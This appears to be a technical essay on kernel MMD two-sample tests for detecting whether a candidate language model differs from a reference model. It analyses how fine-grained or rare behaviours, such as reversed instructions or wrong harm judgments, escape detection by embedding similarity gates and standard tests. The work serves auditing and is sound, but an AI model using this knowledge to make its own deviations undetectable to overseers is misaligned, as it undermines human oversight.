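Borovitskiy, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes on Finite Spaces of Graphs*, prove that parities are the eigenfunctions of every kernel on binary strings that depends only on the Hamming distance, and that the weight of a parity depends only on its order. Their strings encode networks, with one bit for each possible link, and their paper too calls the components low-frequency and high-frequency. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) shows that the parity of all the input bits, though easy to write down, is hard for any kernel method to learn if rotating the inputs leaves its kernel unchanged.

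To see how the weights affect a test, suppose each text has ten tokens, each 0 or 1, and the reference model is equally likely to produce any of the 1,024 possible texts. The candidate produces only the 512 texts with an even number of 1s at j chosen positions, all with equal probability. The total variation distance between the models is 1/2 for every j. The tokens at any set of positions that omits at least one of the chosen j have the same distribution under both models. The table shows how many outputs from each model are needed for the squared MMD to equal three standard deviations of its estimate, using the noise formula from the first section.

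| Tokens in the parity | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 35 | 271 |
| 2 | 248 | 104 | 271 |
| 3 | 2,200 | 313 | 271 |
| 5 | 181,000 | 2,800 | 271 |
| 10 | 10.7 billion | 685,000 | 271 |

As in the clock example, the smallest counts are somewhat too low. A tester who knew the reference distribution and the chosen positions could reject equality after five candidate outputs, because the reference model has only a 1 in 32 chance of producing five outputs in a row with even parity.

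The parameter ρ is equivalent to a bandwidth. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (Doumont, Picheny and colleagues, 2025) shows that a kernel of the form ρ^H is a Gaussian kernel applied to one-hot encodings, which replace each token with a list of zeros and a single 1 in the place assigned to that token. The squared distance between two encoded texts is twice their Hamming distance H, so ρ = e^(−1/σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. A ρ of 0.8 corresponds to a bandwidth of about 2.1, and a narrower bandwidth means a smaller ρ.

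Their formulas also cover larger vocabularies. With g possible tokens at each position, the factor per token becomes (1 − ρ)/(1 + (g − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.8, it is 1/41 for ten tokens and about 1/513,000 for the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3. The last figure exaggerates the difficulty, because a position with g tokens has g − 1 independent patterns instead of one, so the weight is divided among more of them, and because only a few tokens are likely at any position in real text.

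Kernels of this form are already used to compare sequence models. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (Glaser, Paul and colleagues, 2024) uses one, adjusted for length, to check whether a protein-design model produces the same distribution of amino-acid sequences as nature does for a given protein shape.

### Kernels that compare tokens directly

For language models, Gao and colleagues compared three main string kernels. Two of them are the extremes of the family ρ^H.

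At ρ = 0 the kernel is the exact-match kernel from the end of the previous section, also called the one-hot kernel. It gives every parity the same weight, which is why the last column of the table is constant. No difference is therefore high-frequency for this kernel, but under it two completions that differ by one comma are as dissimilar as two completions in different languages.

At the other extreme, as ρ approaches 1, ρ^H is approximately 1 − (1 − ρ)H. The constant doesn't affect the MMD, and the remaining term is a multiple of the Hamming kernel. Terms of order two and above disappear in this limit, so the Hamming kernel compares only the token frequencies at each position.

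Suppose the candidate answers AB or BA, each with probability one half, and the reference answers AA or BB, each with probability one half. The two models never give the same answer. But under both of them the first token is A half the time, and so is the second. The Hamming MMD is therefore zero. The three averages in its formula confirm this:

- Two independent candidate answers are identical half the time, with a score of 2, and otherwise have no match, so their average similarity is 1.
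- Two independent reference answers also have an average similarity of 1, for the same reason.
- A candidate answer and a reference answer always match in exactly one position, so their average similarity is 1 as well.

The squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0, so no number of samples will reveal the difference. The kernel ρ^H does detect it, with a squared MMD of (1 − ρ)², or 0.04 at ρ = 0.8. If the models instead differed completely in their first token and had the same distribution over the second, the squared MMD would be 0.36, nine times as large.

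The letters can stand for a request and a judgment of it. Suppose a prompt asks a model to invent a request and judge it. The reference model answers "harmless, allow" or "harmful, refuse" equally often, and the candidate answers "harmless, refuse" or "harmful, allow" equally often. The candidate is wrong every time, but the Hamming MMD is still zero. If each prompt instead supplies the request, the first word is fixed and the models differ only in the second. The kernel compares completions of the same prompt, so the difference now has order one and the test detects it easily. The order of a difference therefore depends on the prompts as well as the models.

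The Hamming kernel can also exaggerate a difference. If the candidate adds one word to the start of each answer, every later token shifts by one place and most of the matches disappear, although the content is the same. Gao and colleagues found the Hamming kernel the most effective of their kernels with small samples, which suggests that most of the changes they tested altered token frequencies. They suspected that it missed one kind of change, the rounding of a model's weights to 16 bits.

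The third kernel, the all-substrings kernel, counts shared stretches of consecutive tokens:

k(y, y′) = Σ_s n_s(y) n_s(y′)

where n_s(y) is the number of times the stretch s occurs in y. Gao and colleagues cite a proof that this kernel is universal, a property that implies it is characteristic. For texts of bounded length there is a short argument. A text of the maximum length contains itself, and no other text contains it, so the average count of that stretch is the probability of the text. Once the probabilities of the longest texts are known, the same reasoning gives those of the next longest, and so on down. In the two-letter example, the average counts of A and of B agree, but AB, BA, AA and BB each differ by one half, so the squared MMD is 1.

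This kernel takes much more computation than the Hamming kernel. Computing it directly for two 50-token completions means considering 2,500 pairs of starting positions, while the Hamming kernel needs 50 comparisons. For texts of 1,000 characters, the figures are a million and 1,000. Gao and colleagues found it so slow that they simulated its threshold with 100 repetitions instead of 1,000. The kernel also gives great weight to repetition. Unless the tester rescales it to make every self-similarity equal to 1, a completion that repeats one token 50 times has a similarity of 42,925 with itself, compared with 1,275 for a completion of 50 different tokens.

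Although this kernel is universal, it is not very sensitive to relationships between distant tokens. Suppose two models differ only in how the first and thirtieth tokens of an answer are related. Any stretch of text that doesn't contain both tokens is equally common in both models' answers. The difference therefore affects the kernel only through shared stretches of at least 30 tokens, which are rare. With ρ^H, differences involving distant tokens are no harder to detect than those involving neighbouring ones, because only the number of tokens involved matters.

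Gao and colleagues also tried the kernel e^(−d), where d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. This kernel solves the problem of the extra word at the start. But each edit multiplies the similarity by 0.37, so two completions 20 edits apart have a similarity of about two billionths. For long, varied answers, the kernel therefore behaves almost like the one-hot kernel.

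### Kernels on sentence embeddings

Many testers would prefer a kernel that treats two texts as similar when they mean the same thing. They can use a sentence-embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred, so that related texts lie close together. They then apply a Gaussian kernel to the lists. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) did this with scientific abstracts, and the test separated human abstracts from GPT-4's with moderate sample sizes.

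Human and GPT-4 abstracts differ in many ways, but texts that differ by a single decisive word are harder to tell apart. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined a deployed system that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. Similarity to the original ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997 for 56 edits that broke the meaning, and from 0.869 to 0.993 for 15 faithful rewrites. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should" had even less effect, and in one of the two sets of edits, every such change scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

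Other embedding models give similar results. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that, with the SONAR model, a long sentence about grant funding had a similarity of 0.98 to its negation but only 0.96 to a version with "very well" inserted. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), a correct answer and its negation had the second-highest similarity of all the pairs compared. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this insensitivity to negation to how researchers define semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves negation out.

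Embeddings do contain some trace of such edits. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by changing nearly all the words, so a measure that responds to wording will rank the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept the same share of the original words, the two best of nine configurations gave the reversal the lower similarity in 79 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The deployed configuration did no better than chance on this kind of comparison. These figures are rough because each group had only ten pairs, all short software or clinical instructions and none source code. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in the text half of models that match captions to images, adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by 31 per cent of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts.

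Whether shifts go in a consistent direction matters more to a two-sample test than to a check on single pairs. A similarity of 0.96 doesn't help flag one rewritten sentence, but small shifts can add up over thousands of outputs if they all go in the same direction. They cancel if they go in opposite directions.

Suppose a prompt asks for one laboratory safety rule, and the reference model draws from 1,000 equally likely rules. Assume that any two different rules have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which puts them at distance 1. Set the bandwidth of the Gaussian kernel to the median distance between outputs, which is 1 here. This is a common rule of thumb that Zakharov and colleagues also use. Finally, assume that adding "not" to a rule always moves its embedding by the same amount in the same direction, that this direction is unrelated to topic, and that the original and negated rules have a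 similarity of 0.96.

Suppose none of the reference model's rules contains "not" and the candidate inserts it in all of them. The squared MMD is then about 0.048. Now suppose half of the rules contain "not" ("do not eat at the bench") and half don't ("wear goggles"), and the candidate reverses every one. Half of the embeddings move one way and half move the other, and the squared MMD falls to about 0.00003. That is about 1,500 times smaller, although the candidate gets every rule wrong in both cases. With cosine similarity itself as the kernel, the MMD in the second case would be exactly zero. Real shifts are less uniform in direction, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

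The second case is a high-frequency difference in the original, geometric sense. The candidate is more likely than the reference to say "eat at the bench" and less likely to say "do not eat at the bench", and these two sentences are only 0.28 apart with a bandwidth of 1. This case also has the structure of the AB example, since both models mention each topic equally often and use "not" equally often, and differ only in how often they pair each topic with "not".

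Variation in wording makes the test even harder. When a model phrases the same rule in many ways, its embeddings spread out, and Frias found that an ordinary rewrite can move an embedding as far as reversing the meaning does. This spread adds noise to the estimate without increasing the distance between the models.

A Gaussian kernel on embeddings is characteristic for texts only if different texts always have different embeddings. An embedding model that uses only the beginning of a long text does not meet this condition.

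### Exact repeats or pooled evidence

The one-hot kernel did well in the table because there were only 1,024 possible texts, so repeats were common. With 50 binary tokens instead of ten, there are about 10^15 possible texts, and by the same calculation the one-hot kernel needs 285 million outputs from each model to detect a parity of any order. The kernel with ρ = 0.8 needs only 70 outputs for a single token and 461,000 for a parity over five. It needs fewer outputs than the one-hot kernel for parities over up to seven tokens, but more from eight onwards.

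How often a model repeats a completion depends on how predictable the model is. Suppose a tester collects ten completions of 50 tokens for each of 25 prompts, which gives 1,125 pairs of completions from the same model and prompt. If two completions that have matched so far have a 90% chance of matching on the next token, about six of these pairs will be identical. If the chance is 80%, the expected number is 0.016, and the one-hot kernel will almost certainly be zero for every pair.

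A smooth kernel gets some information from every pair of texts. Under the Hamming kernel, each completion adds to the token counts at all 50 positions, even if the whole text never recurs. Under an embedding kernel, a paraphrase counts as nearly the same answer. This pooling lets a test work with a few hundred completions, but it also treats texts that differ by a few tokens as nearly interchangeable, even when those tokens reverse the meaning. Whether a smooth kernel is the better choice depends on the order of the difference, which the tester usually doesn't know beforehand.

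## Can a better choice of kernel recover the missed differences?

Some kernels work much better than others when the tester doesn't know whether a difference is broad or fine. In the clock example, replacing the Gaussian kernel with a Laplacian kernel of the same bandwidth, 0.5, cuts the sample needed for the one-hour pattern from 1.8 billion answers per model to about 920. The twelve-hour pattern needs 31 answers with either kernel. The Laplacian does better because its spectrum falls more slowly with frequency, and it takes no extra computation. Statisticians have developed more systematic remedies, all of which change how much weight a test gives to different patterns.

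### The smallest difference a test can promise to find

Statisticians use the minimax separation to compare tests. It depends on the level α, a tolerated miss rate δ, a class of pairs of distributions and a distance between the distributions in a pair. It is the smallest distance Δ for which some level-α test has probability at most δ of missing any given pair in the class that is at least Δ apart. The same test must work for all these pairs, so the hardest pair to detect determines the minimax separation. A test is minimax optimal if it achieves this separation up to a constant factor.

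Whether the MMD test is optimal depends on the distance used to measure the difference between the models. Let N be the total number of outputs from both models. Kim and Schrab proved that the ordinary MMD test reaches the best possible rate, N^(−1/2), when the distance is the MMD. Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Li (2022), in *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, instead used ρ² = ½∫(p − q)²/(p + q), a symmetric relative of the chi-squared distance that gives every pattern equal weight. They describe the smoothness of a difference by a number θ, which is larger when more of the difference lies in patterns that the kernel weights heavily. They proved that a fixed-kernel MMD test can't reliably detect values of ρ² below the order of N^(−2θ/(2θ+1)). If the kernel's i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−β), the best possible test can detect values down to the order of N^(−4θβ/(4θβ+1)), for θ of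 at least 1/2.

For θ = 1/2 and β = 2 (a decay rate typical of the Laplacian kernel on an interval), the exponent is 1/2 for the MMD test and 4/5 for the best test. To detect a ρ² one tenth as large, the MMD test then needs 100 times as many outputs, and the best test needs 18 times as many.

For outputs with d coordinates and differences of smoothness s, the best rate under the squared L2 distance (the integrated squared difference between the densities) was N^(−4s/(4s+d)). To see roughly where this rate comes from, suppose a test gives equal weight to all frequencies up to a cutoff 1/t and ignores the rest.

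- Smoothness limits the part of the squared difference above the cutoff to the order of t^(2s).
- About t^(−d) independent waves lie below the cutoff. Each adds noise of order 1/N to the estimate, and independent noise adds up like a square root, so the total is of order t^(−d/2)/N.

A higher cutoff leaves out less of the difference but adds more noise. The omitted part and the noise are equal at t = N^(−2/(4s+d)), where both are N^(−4s/(4s+d)).

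### Shrinking the bandwidth

A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth h gives roughly equal weight to frequencies up to 1/h. The tester should therefore set h close to the t from this calculation and shrink it as the sample grows. Li and Yuan (2019) proved in *On the Optimality of Gaussian Kernel Based Nonparametric Tests against Smooth Alternatives* that a Gaussian kernel test with a suitable shrinking bandwidth is minimax optimal against smooth differences. This test takes no more computation than the ordinary one.

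With s = 1 and one coordinate, the bandwidth should be about 6.3 times narrower for 100,000 outputs than for 1,000. With 100 coordinates, it should be only 8 or 9 per cent narrower, so this remedy helps very little in high dimension.

The right bandwidth also depends on s, which the tester doesn't know. Schrab notes in *MMDAgg & KSDAgg* that the median rule of thumb has no guarantee of power. In the Blobs benchmark, used in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020), most of the variation in the data is unrelated to the difference between P and Q, which occurs on a smaller length scale. The median distance reflects the larger variation, so the rule sets the bandwidth too wide. A narrow bandwidth isn't always better, though. When Hagrass and colleagues varied the bandwidth of their own test with a Gaussian kernel, narrow bandwidths worked better on a rippled density, but wide ones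 worked better on images of handwritten digits.

### Trying many bandwidths at once

*MMD-based Aggregated Two-Sample Test* presents MMDAgg, which avoids the choice by running the test at many bandwidths on the full sample.

1. Choose a grid of bandwidths.
2. Compute the estimate of the squared MMD at each bandwidth, on the real samples and on many resampled versions of them.
3. Set a threshold for each bandwidth so that, if the models were the same, at least one estimate would exceed its threshold with probability α.
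4. Reject P = Q if any of the real estimates exceeds its threshold.

The third step needs a second set of resamples and a numerical search. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) ran MMDAgg with 1,999 resamples in each set and 50 search steps. With 1,000 outputs per model and ten bandwidths, this requires about 160 billion additions, a modest amount of computation for current hardware.

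Searching over bandwidths also loses little statistical power. The third step can be done simply by testing each of ten bandwidths at level 0.005 instead of 0.05. If the noise were normal, this would raise the threshold from 1.6 to 2.6 standard deviations, and the tester would need about a third more outputs for 90 per cent power. MMDAgg's threshold is less strict, because tests at neighbouring bandwidths tend to reject together. MMDAgg reaches the optimal rate without knowing s, except that N becomes N/log log N, and log log N is below 3 for a million outputs. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) derives the large-sample power of such combined tests against small differences.

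Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) combine the kernels into a single number instead. Their test, MMD-FUSE, uses a soft maximum. In its simplest form this is

(1/c) log( average over kernels of exp(c × estimated squared MMD) )

This is close to the average of the estimates when c is small and to the largest estimate when c is large. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains that a plain maximum works badly because it grows as the tester adds kernels, even irrelevant ones, and because the scale of the estimates varies with the bandwidth. Permutation still corrects the false-alarm rate, since the shuffled maxima grow as well, but the kernels with the noisiest estimates then set the threshold for all the others. A version of the statistic in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) divides each estimate by a measure of its scale before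 combining them.

MMD-FUSE can use many more kernels with little loss of sensitivity. Schrab reports in *MMD-FUSE* that the test, run at significance level α, misses a difference with probability at most β if the squared MMD under one of r equally weighted kernels is at least a constant times (1/n)(1/β² + log(1/α) + log r), where n is the size of the smaller sample. For β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, going from 10 kernels to 100 raises this threshold by about 2 per cent. In an experiment by Biggs and colleagues, the test distinguished CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection built to resemble it, with power 0.937.

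Aggregation can help only if at least one kernel in the grid is sensitive to the difference. The Hamming kernel has no bandwidth to vary, but even if it did, a grid of bandwidths would still miss a difference only in how often two tokens occur together.

### Undoing the down-weighting

Spectral regularisation keeps the kernel and changes the weights directly. In the weighted sum for the squared MMD, Hagrass and colleagues replace each eigenvalue λᵢ by λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ), where λ is a small positive number. Patterns with eigenvalues well above λ get a weight close to 1. Patterns with eigenvalues far below λ still get much smaller weights, but the ratio between the two is much less extreme than before. The procedure has four steps.

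1. Set aside some outputs from both models and use them to estimate the patterns and their eigenvalues.
2. Compute the reweighted squared MMD on the remaining outputs.
3. Shuffle the remaining outputs to get a threshold.
4. Repeat for a grid of values of λ, and usually of bandwidths, with a stricter level for each combination.

In the earlier example of ten-token texts and the kernel 0.8^H, detecting a parity over five tokens required 181,000 outputs from each model. With λ = 0.000006 and patterns taken from the reference distribution, it requires about 340. However, the test becomes less sensitive to simple differences. Detecting a change in one token now requires about 170 outputs instead of 28, because hundreds of other patterns contribute noise at nearly full weight.

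The tester also has to estimate the patterns. In Hagrass and Sriperumbudur's theory, this step requires somewhat more than 1/λ outputs, which here means at least 170,000. These can come from the reference model if it runs on the tester's own machines, and the candidate then has to supply only a few hundred. This works when there is no output that the candidate produces vastly more often than the reference does, a condition that fails if the candidate has an entirely new behaviour. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur therefore also analyse a version that mixes some candidate outputs into the estimate, which loses some sensitivity when the difference is rough.

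Computation grows with the cube of the sample size in the worst case, compared with the square for the MMD test. Estimating the patterns from a small set of outputs reduces this. Hagrass and colleagues suggest using a twentieth of the outputs, far fewer than the theory requires.

In one experiment, the reference was a uniform density and the candidate was the same density with up to six small perturbations, each with a random sign. Over 500 repetitions, the regularised test had clearly higher power than MMDAgg, especially with many perturbations. In another experiment, the reference consisted of images of all ten digits, reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, and the candidate left out some digits. With 500 images from each, the regularised test again did best in the hardest comparisons, such as when only the eights were missing. But an older test based on average distances between outputs had slightly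 higher power to detect a shift in the mean of a normal distribution, which is a very low-frequency difference.

These experiments also show a practical problem with large grids. Hagrass and colleagues combined about 23 values of λ with 14 bandwidths, so they had to test each of the 322 combinations at a level of 0.05/322. Setting a threshold that strict by permutation takes more than 6,000 shuffles, but they used 250 because each shuffle took a lot of computation. The formal guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover so few shuffles. The measured false-alarm rates with 250 shuffles were between 0.008 and 0.038, below the overall level of 0.05, but with 100 shuffles the rate reached 0.094.

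### Why the two remedies are related

Shrinking the bandwidth and regularising the spectrum come from separate lines of research, but Hagrass and Sriperumbudur (November 2026) show that both are ways to meet the same condition. For a translation-invariant kernel and differences of smoothness s, the regularised distance captures every squared difference of size Δ or more if the kernel's spectrum is at least a constant times λ at all frequencies up to Δ^(−1/(2s)). This condition is also necessary, up to constants, for kernels whose spectrum falls like a power of the frequency, such as the Laplacian.

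A tester can meet this condition by lowering λ until it is below the spectrum at the highest frequency that matters. They can also narrow the bandwidth, which stretches the spectrum so that it stays nearly flat up to that frequency. The ordinary MMD test is the special case in which the regulariser multiplies every weight by the same constant. This constant doesn't affect a permutation test, so a tester using MMD can adjust only the bandwidth. This is true of both the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, although the Laplacian does much better at any given sample size before the bandwidth is adjusted.

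| What changes as N grows | Kernel | Patterns estimated from the test's own outputs | Patterns known or freely sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth only (MMD test) | Gaussian or Laplacian | Best possible rate | Best possible rate |
| λ only | Laplacian | Best possible rate if s > (d + 2)/4 | Best possible rate |
| λ only | Gaussian | Logarithmic rate | N^(−2s/(2s+d)) |

The MMD test does not estimate patterns, so the last two columns do not affect it. The results for the Laplacian kernel with a fixed bandwidth assume that the outputs lie in a bounded region.

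The Gaussian kernel does badly with a fixed bandwidth because its spectrum falls quickly. To recover a frequency ω with bandwidth σ, λ must be about e^(−σ²ω²/2), but patterns estimated from N outputs are reliable only for λ above roughly (log N)/N. This limits ω to about √(2 log N)/σ, which is 4.3/σ for 10,000 outputs and 6.1/σ for 100 million. For a one-dimensional Laplacian kernel, the same calculation gives limits of about 33/σ and 2,300/σ. A tester who prefers the Gaussian kernel therefore still has to shrink its bandwidth. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur show this only within their own analysis and leave open whether a better argument could give a fixed Gaussian kernel a better rate.

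In theory, a Laplacian kernel with one bandwidth and a grid of values of λ is enough. They still recommend a grid over both bandwidth and λ, because minimax theory concerns the hardest difference in a class, while the best bandwidth for an actual difference depends on that difference's scale and shape.

### Learning the kernel from the data

A grid contains only kernels that someone chose in advance. The alternative is to learn the kernel from the data. In a deep kernel, a neural network turns each output into a list of features, and a standard kernel compares the lists. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) describes the usual procedure.

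1. Split the outputs of each model into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, adjust the network to maximise the estimated squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation.
3. Freeze the network and run a permutation test on the test part.

The ratio in the second step is a proxy for the test's power. The split is necessary because a kernel chosen to separate two samples will separate them even when the models are the same. For example, if a tester tries ten unrelated kernels, keeps the best and tests it at level 0.05 on the same outputs, the false-alarm rate is about 40 per cent.

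*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) found that learned deep kernels outperformed simpler kernels, and that training them for test power worked better than training the network as a classifier. According to *Meta Two-Sample Testing*, tests that train a classifier to tell the two samples apart are essentially a special case of testing with learned deep kernels.

The main drawback of learning a kernel is that it leaves less data for the test. When a difference is small, the number of standard deviations by which it stands out is proportional to the size of the test sample. Using half the outputs for training therefore turns three standard deviations into one and a half, and power falls from about 0.9 to about 0.45 unless the learned kernel makes up for the loss. It often can, because the right kernel may improve the signal by a factor of hundreds. But the network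 also needs enough training outputs to find the difference. With too few, it fits noise, and the test is left with a useless kernel and half the sample.

*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* shows how to avoid splitting the data for simpler choices, such as how to weight a fixed set of kernels. It uses all the data both to choose the kernel and to run the test, then corrects the test's threshold for this reuse. Its tests had higher power than those that split the data.

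A learned kernel can also help the tester find what changed. In *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison*, Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023) learn one weight for each coordinate by maximising the same ratio, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The coordinates that keep a large weight indicate where the two samples differ. This kernel can also detect differences that lie only in how coordinates are related, which some earlier methods miss because they examine each coordinate separately.

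### Testing at a few points or frequencies

The test of Chwialkowski and colleagues compares mean embeddings at a few random points, but the tester can also choose or learn the points. The tester computes each output's similarity to each of J points t₁, …, t_J, which gives J numbers per output. The test compares the averages of these numbers between the two models and scales the differences by their estimated covariance. When P = Q, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with J degrees of freedom, so the tester doesn't need to shuffle the outputs. The number of kernel evaluations grows in proportion to n instead of n². With 1,000 outputs per model and ten points, the test needs 20,000 evaluations, compared with about two million for the full MMD test.

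A test can also compare the models at a set of frequencies instead of points. In the clock example, a test that compares the averages of sin(jx) and cos(jx) for j from 1 to 20 detects any candidate with m up to 20 about nine times in ten, using fewer than 150 answers from each model. But it can't detect the candidate with m = 21 at any sample size, because that candidate's averages at the first 20 frequencies are the same as the reference's. A test that uses random points in the output space can eventually detect this difference, though the number of answers needed may be very large. A recent version of this kind of test, one of those compared in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, combines several locations with several kernels.

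### A limited supply of power

All these methods make a test more sensitive to some differences but less sensitive to others, and no test can avoid this tradeoff. Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that any test has substantial power against small differences in only a finite number of unrelated directions, and that the choice of test determines those directions in advance.

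A short calculation shows how few they can be. Take a reference density q and an infinite list of bounded patterns ψ₁, ψ₂, …, which have mean 0 and variance 1 under q and are uncorrelated with one another. Let the i-th candidate have density q(1 + 2ψᵢ/√n), and draw n outputs from it. A tester who knows q and i can detect this candidate about 64 per cent of the time at level 0.05. Now take any single test of level α, and let βᵢ be its power against the i-th candidate. The likelihood ratios of different candidates are uncorrelated under q, and it follows that

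Σ (βᵢ − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e⁴ − 1)

At level 0.05 the right-hand side is about 2.5. Each candidate that the test detects at least half the time adds at least 0.45², or about 0.2, to the left-hand side, so there can be at most 12 of them in the infinite list. The bound is the same for every n. A larger sample makes smaller differences detectable, but the same limit applies to the differences that are only just detectable at that sample size.

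An MMD test has most of its limited power to detect differences in the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. Regularisation and aggregation spread that power more evenly, and a learned kernel concentrates it on the differences found in the training data.

### High dimension and text

Sentence embeddings typically have several hundred dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance Based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions* (Ramdas et al., 2015) showed that kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows, if the overall size of the difference stays fixed.

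Suppose each output consists of d independent normal coordinates with variance 1, and the candidate differs only in the mean of one coordinate, which is shifted by 1. With the inner product as the kernel, the squared MMD is 1 for every d, but every coordinate adds noise to the estimate, so its standard deviation is √(8d)/n with n outputs per model. For the squared MMD to equal three standard deviations, we need about 85 outputs per model with 100 coordinates and about 850 with 10,000.

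MMD tests detect fine-grained differences less well than shifts in the mean. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) describes earlier results for data whose dimension is far larger than the sample size. In that setting, MMD permutation tests respond mainly to the means of the coordinates and the sum of their variances. If two models have the same distribution for each coordinate and differ only in the dependence between coordinates, the test's power doesn't tend to 1.

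This happens because distances become nearly equal. With 768 independent coordinates, the squared distance between two outputs varies by only about 5 per cent around its average. Over this range, a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth is almost linear in the squared distance, and a kernel of that form can detect only differences in means. A much narrower bandwidth doesn't help, because it makes all pairs of outputs almost equally dissimilar. The effect is weaker in real embeddings, because their coordinates are correlated and the outputs vary mostly in fewer directions. Gao and Shao prove that an MMD test can also detect differences in covariances and higher-order features when the sample is large enough relative to the dimension. Their version takes its threshold from the normal distribution, so it doesn't need shuffling.

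Another difficulty is that all the optimal rates for outputs with d coordinates assume the difference is smooth. This means that if the candidate produces one output more often than the reference does, it also tends to produce nearby outputs more often. A model trained to reverse its instructions breaks this pattern, because an instruction and its reversal have nearly the same embedding. Embeddings of texts of bounded length are also a finite set of points, so they don't have the kind of density the theory describes. The results of Hagrass and colleagues apply to any kind of data, including strings, but their smoothness condition depends on both the kernel and the unknown difference, so a tester can't check it beforehand.

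Most of the evidence for these methods comes from images and synthetic numbers, but for strings we can calculate what an ideal reweighting would achieve. Texts of 50 tokens, with two possible tokens at each position, have about 2.4 million parities over up to five tokens. If a kernel gives equal weight to all of these and no weight to longer ones, the noise formula implies that the test needs about 13,000 outputs from each model to detect a difference in any one of them. With the kernel 0.8^H, the test needs 461,000 outputs for a five-token parity but only 70 for a change in a single token, so equal weights are much better for the first and far worse for the second. Extending the equal weights to parities over up to ten tokens increases the number of outputs needed to about a million. Extending them to all 50 gives the exact-match kernel, which needs 285 million.

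Larger vocabularies make the problem harder. With 1,000 equally likely tokens at each position, detecting a difference of the same size takes about 300,000 outputs, even if the kernel covers only single tokens and pairs. Real text is more predictable, so there are fewer patterns to cover, but a tester with a few thousand outputs still can't cover all combinations of several tokens. The tester has to decide which combinations matter or learn them from examples.

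## Is a rare behaviour the same as a high-frequency difference?

No, although either one can leave the MMD close to zero. A high-frequency difference does so because of its shape, and a rare behaviour because it appears in only a small share of the outputs. A narrower bandwidth or a learned kernel changes how much weight a test gives to each pattern, but not how often a behaviour occurs.

Developers have good reason to worry about rare behaviour because their own methods produce it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that freshly trained models often give undesirable outputs, and that later training and guardrails only make these outputs improbable. A model that answers enough prompts will still produce some of them.

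### Mass and shape

Suppose the candidate model behaves exactly like the reference in a fraction 1 − ε of its outputs and draws the rest from some other distribution R. Its overall distribution is a mixture:

P = (1 − ε)Q + εR

A mean embedding is an average, so it mixes in the same proportions, and μ_P = (1 − ε)μ_Q + εμ_R. Subtracting μ_Q leaves ε(μ_R − μ_Q). Therefore, for every kernel,

MMD(P, Q) = ε MMD(R, Q)

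The squared MMD shrinks by ε². Writing it as a weighted sum over patterns separates the two causes:

MMD²(P, Q) = ε² Σ λ_l d_l²

Here d_l is the difference between R and Q in the average of the l-th pattern, and λ_l is the kernel's weight for that pattern. Rarity shrinks every term by the same factor. When a behaviour is fine-grained, the large values of d_l fall on patterns with small weights. If a behaviour is both rare and fine-grained, the two reductions multiply.

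Total variation distance also shrinks in proportion to ε, so a rare behaviour leaves the two models close by that measure too, whereas the fine ripples on the 24-hour clock do not leave the distributions close.

The clock shows how the two effects combine. Let the candidate follow the ripple in only some of its answers and name a uniformly random time in the others. With the Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.5, the squared MMD equals three standard deviations of its estimate at these sample sizes per model:

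| Share of answers that follow the ripple | Preferred periods of 12 hours | Preferred periods of 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 1.8 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 3,100 | 180 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 310,000 | 18 trillion |

The Laplacian kernel needed only about 920 answers for the one-hour periods, but it too needs 10,000 times as many, about 9.2 million, if only one answer in 100 follows the ripple.

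A rare behaviour need not be fine-grained. Suppose the reference model names times spread evenly between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and the candidate does the same except that it answers "3 a.m." one time in 100. The odd answers form a tight cluster at least six hours from any normal one, so the kernel counts them as almost entirely dissimilar to normal answers. The squared MMD between R and Q is about 1.5, out of a possible 2, so smoothing hides very little. The squared MMD between the two models is still only 0.00015, because the 1.5 is multiplied by ε², which is 0.0001 here.

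### One sighting or hundreds

Suppose a behaviour is easy to distinguish from normal outputs, with a squared MMD(R, Q) of 0.5, and the estimator has a standard deviation of 0.9/n, as in the clock example. The squared MMD between the models, 0.5ε², equals three standard deviations, 2.7/n, when n = 5.4/ε². A kernel test therefore needs roughly 54,000 outputs from each model at ε = 0.01 and 5.4 million at ε = 0.001.

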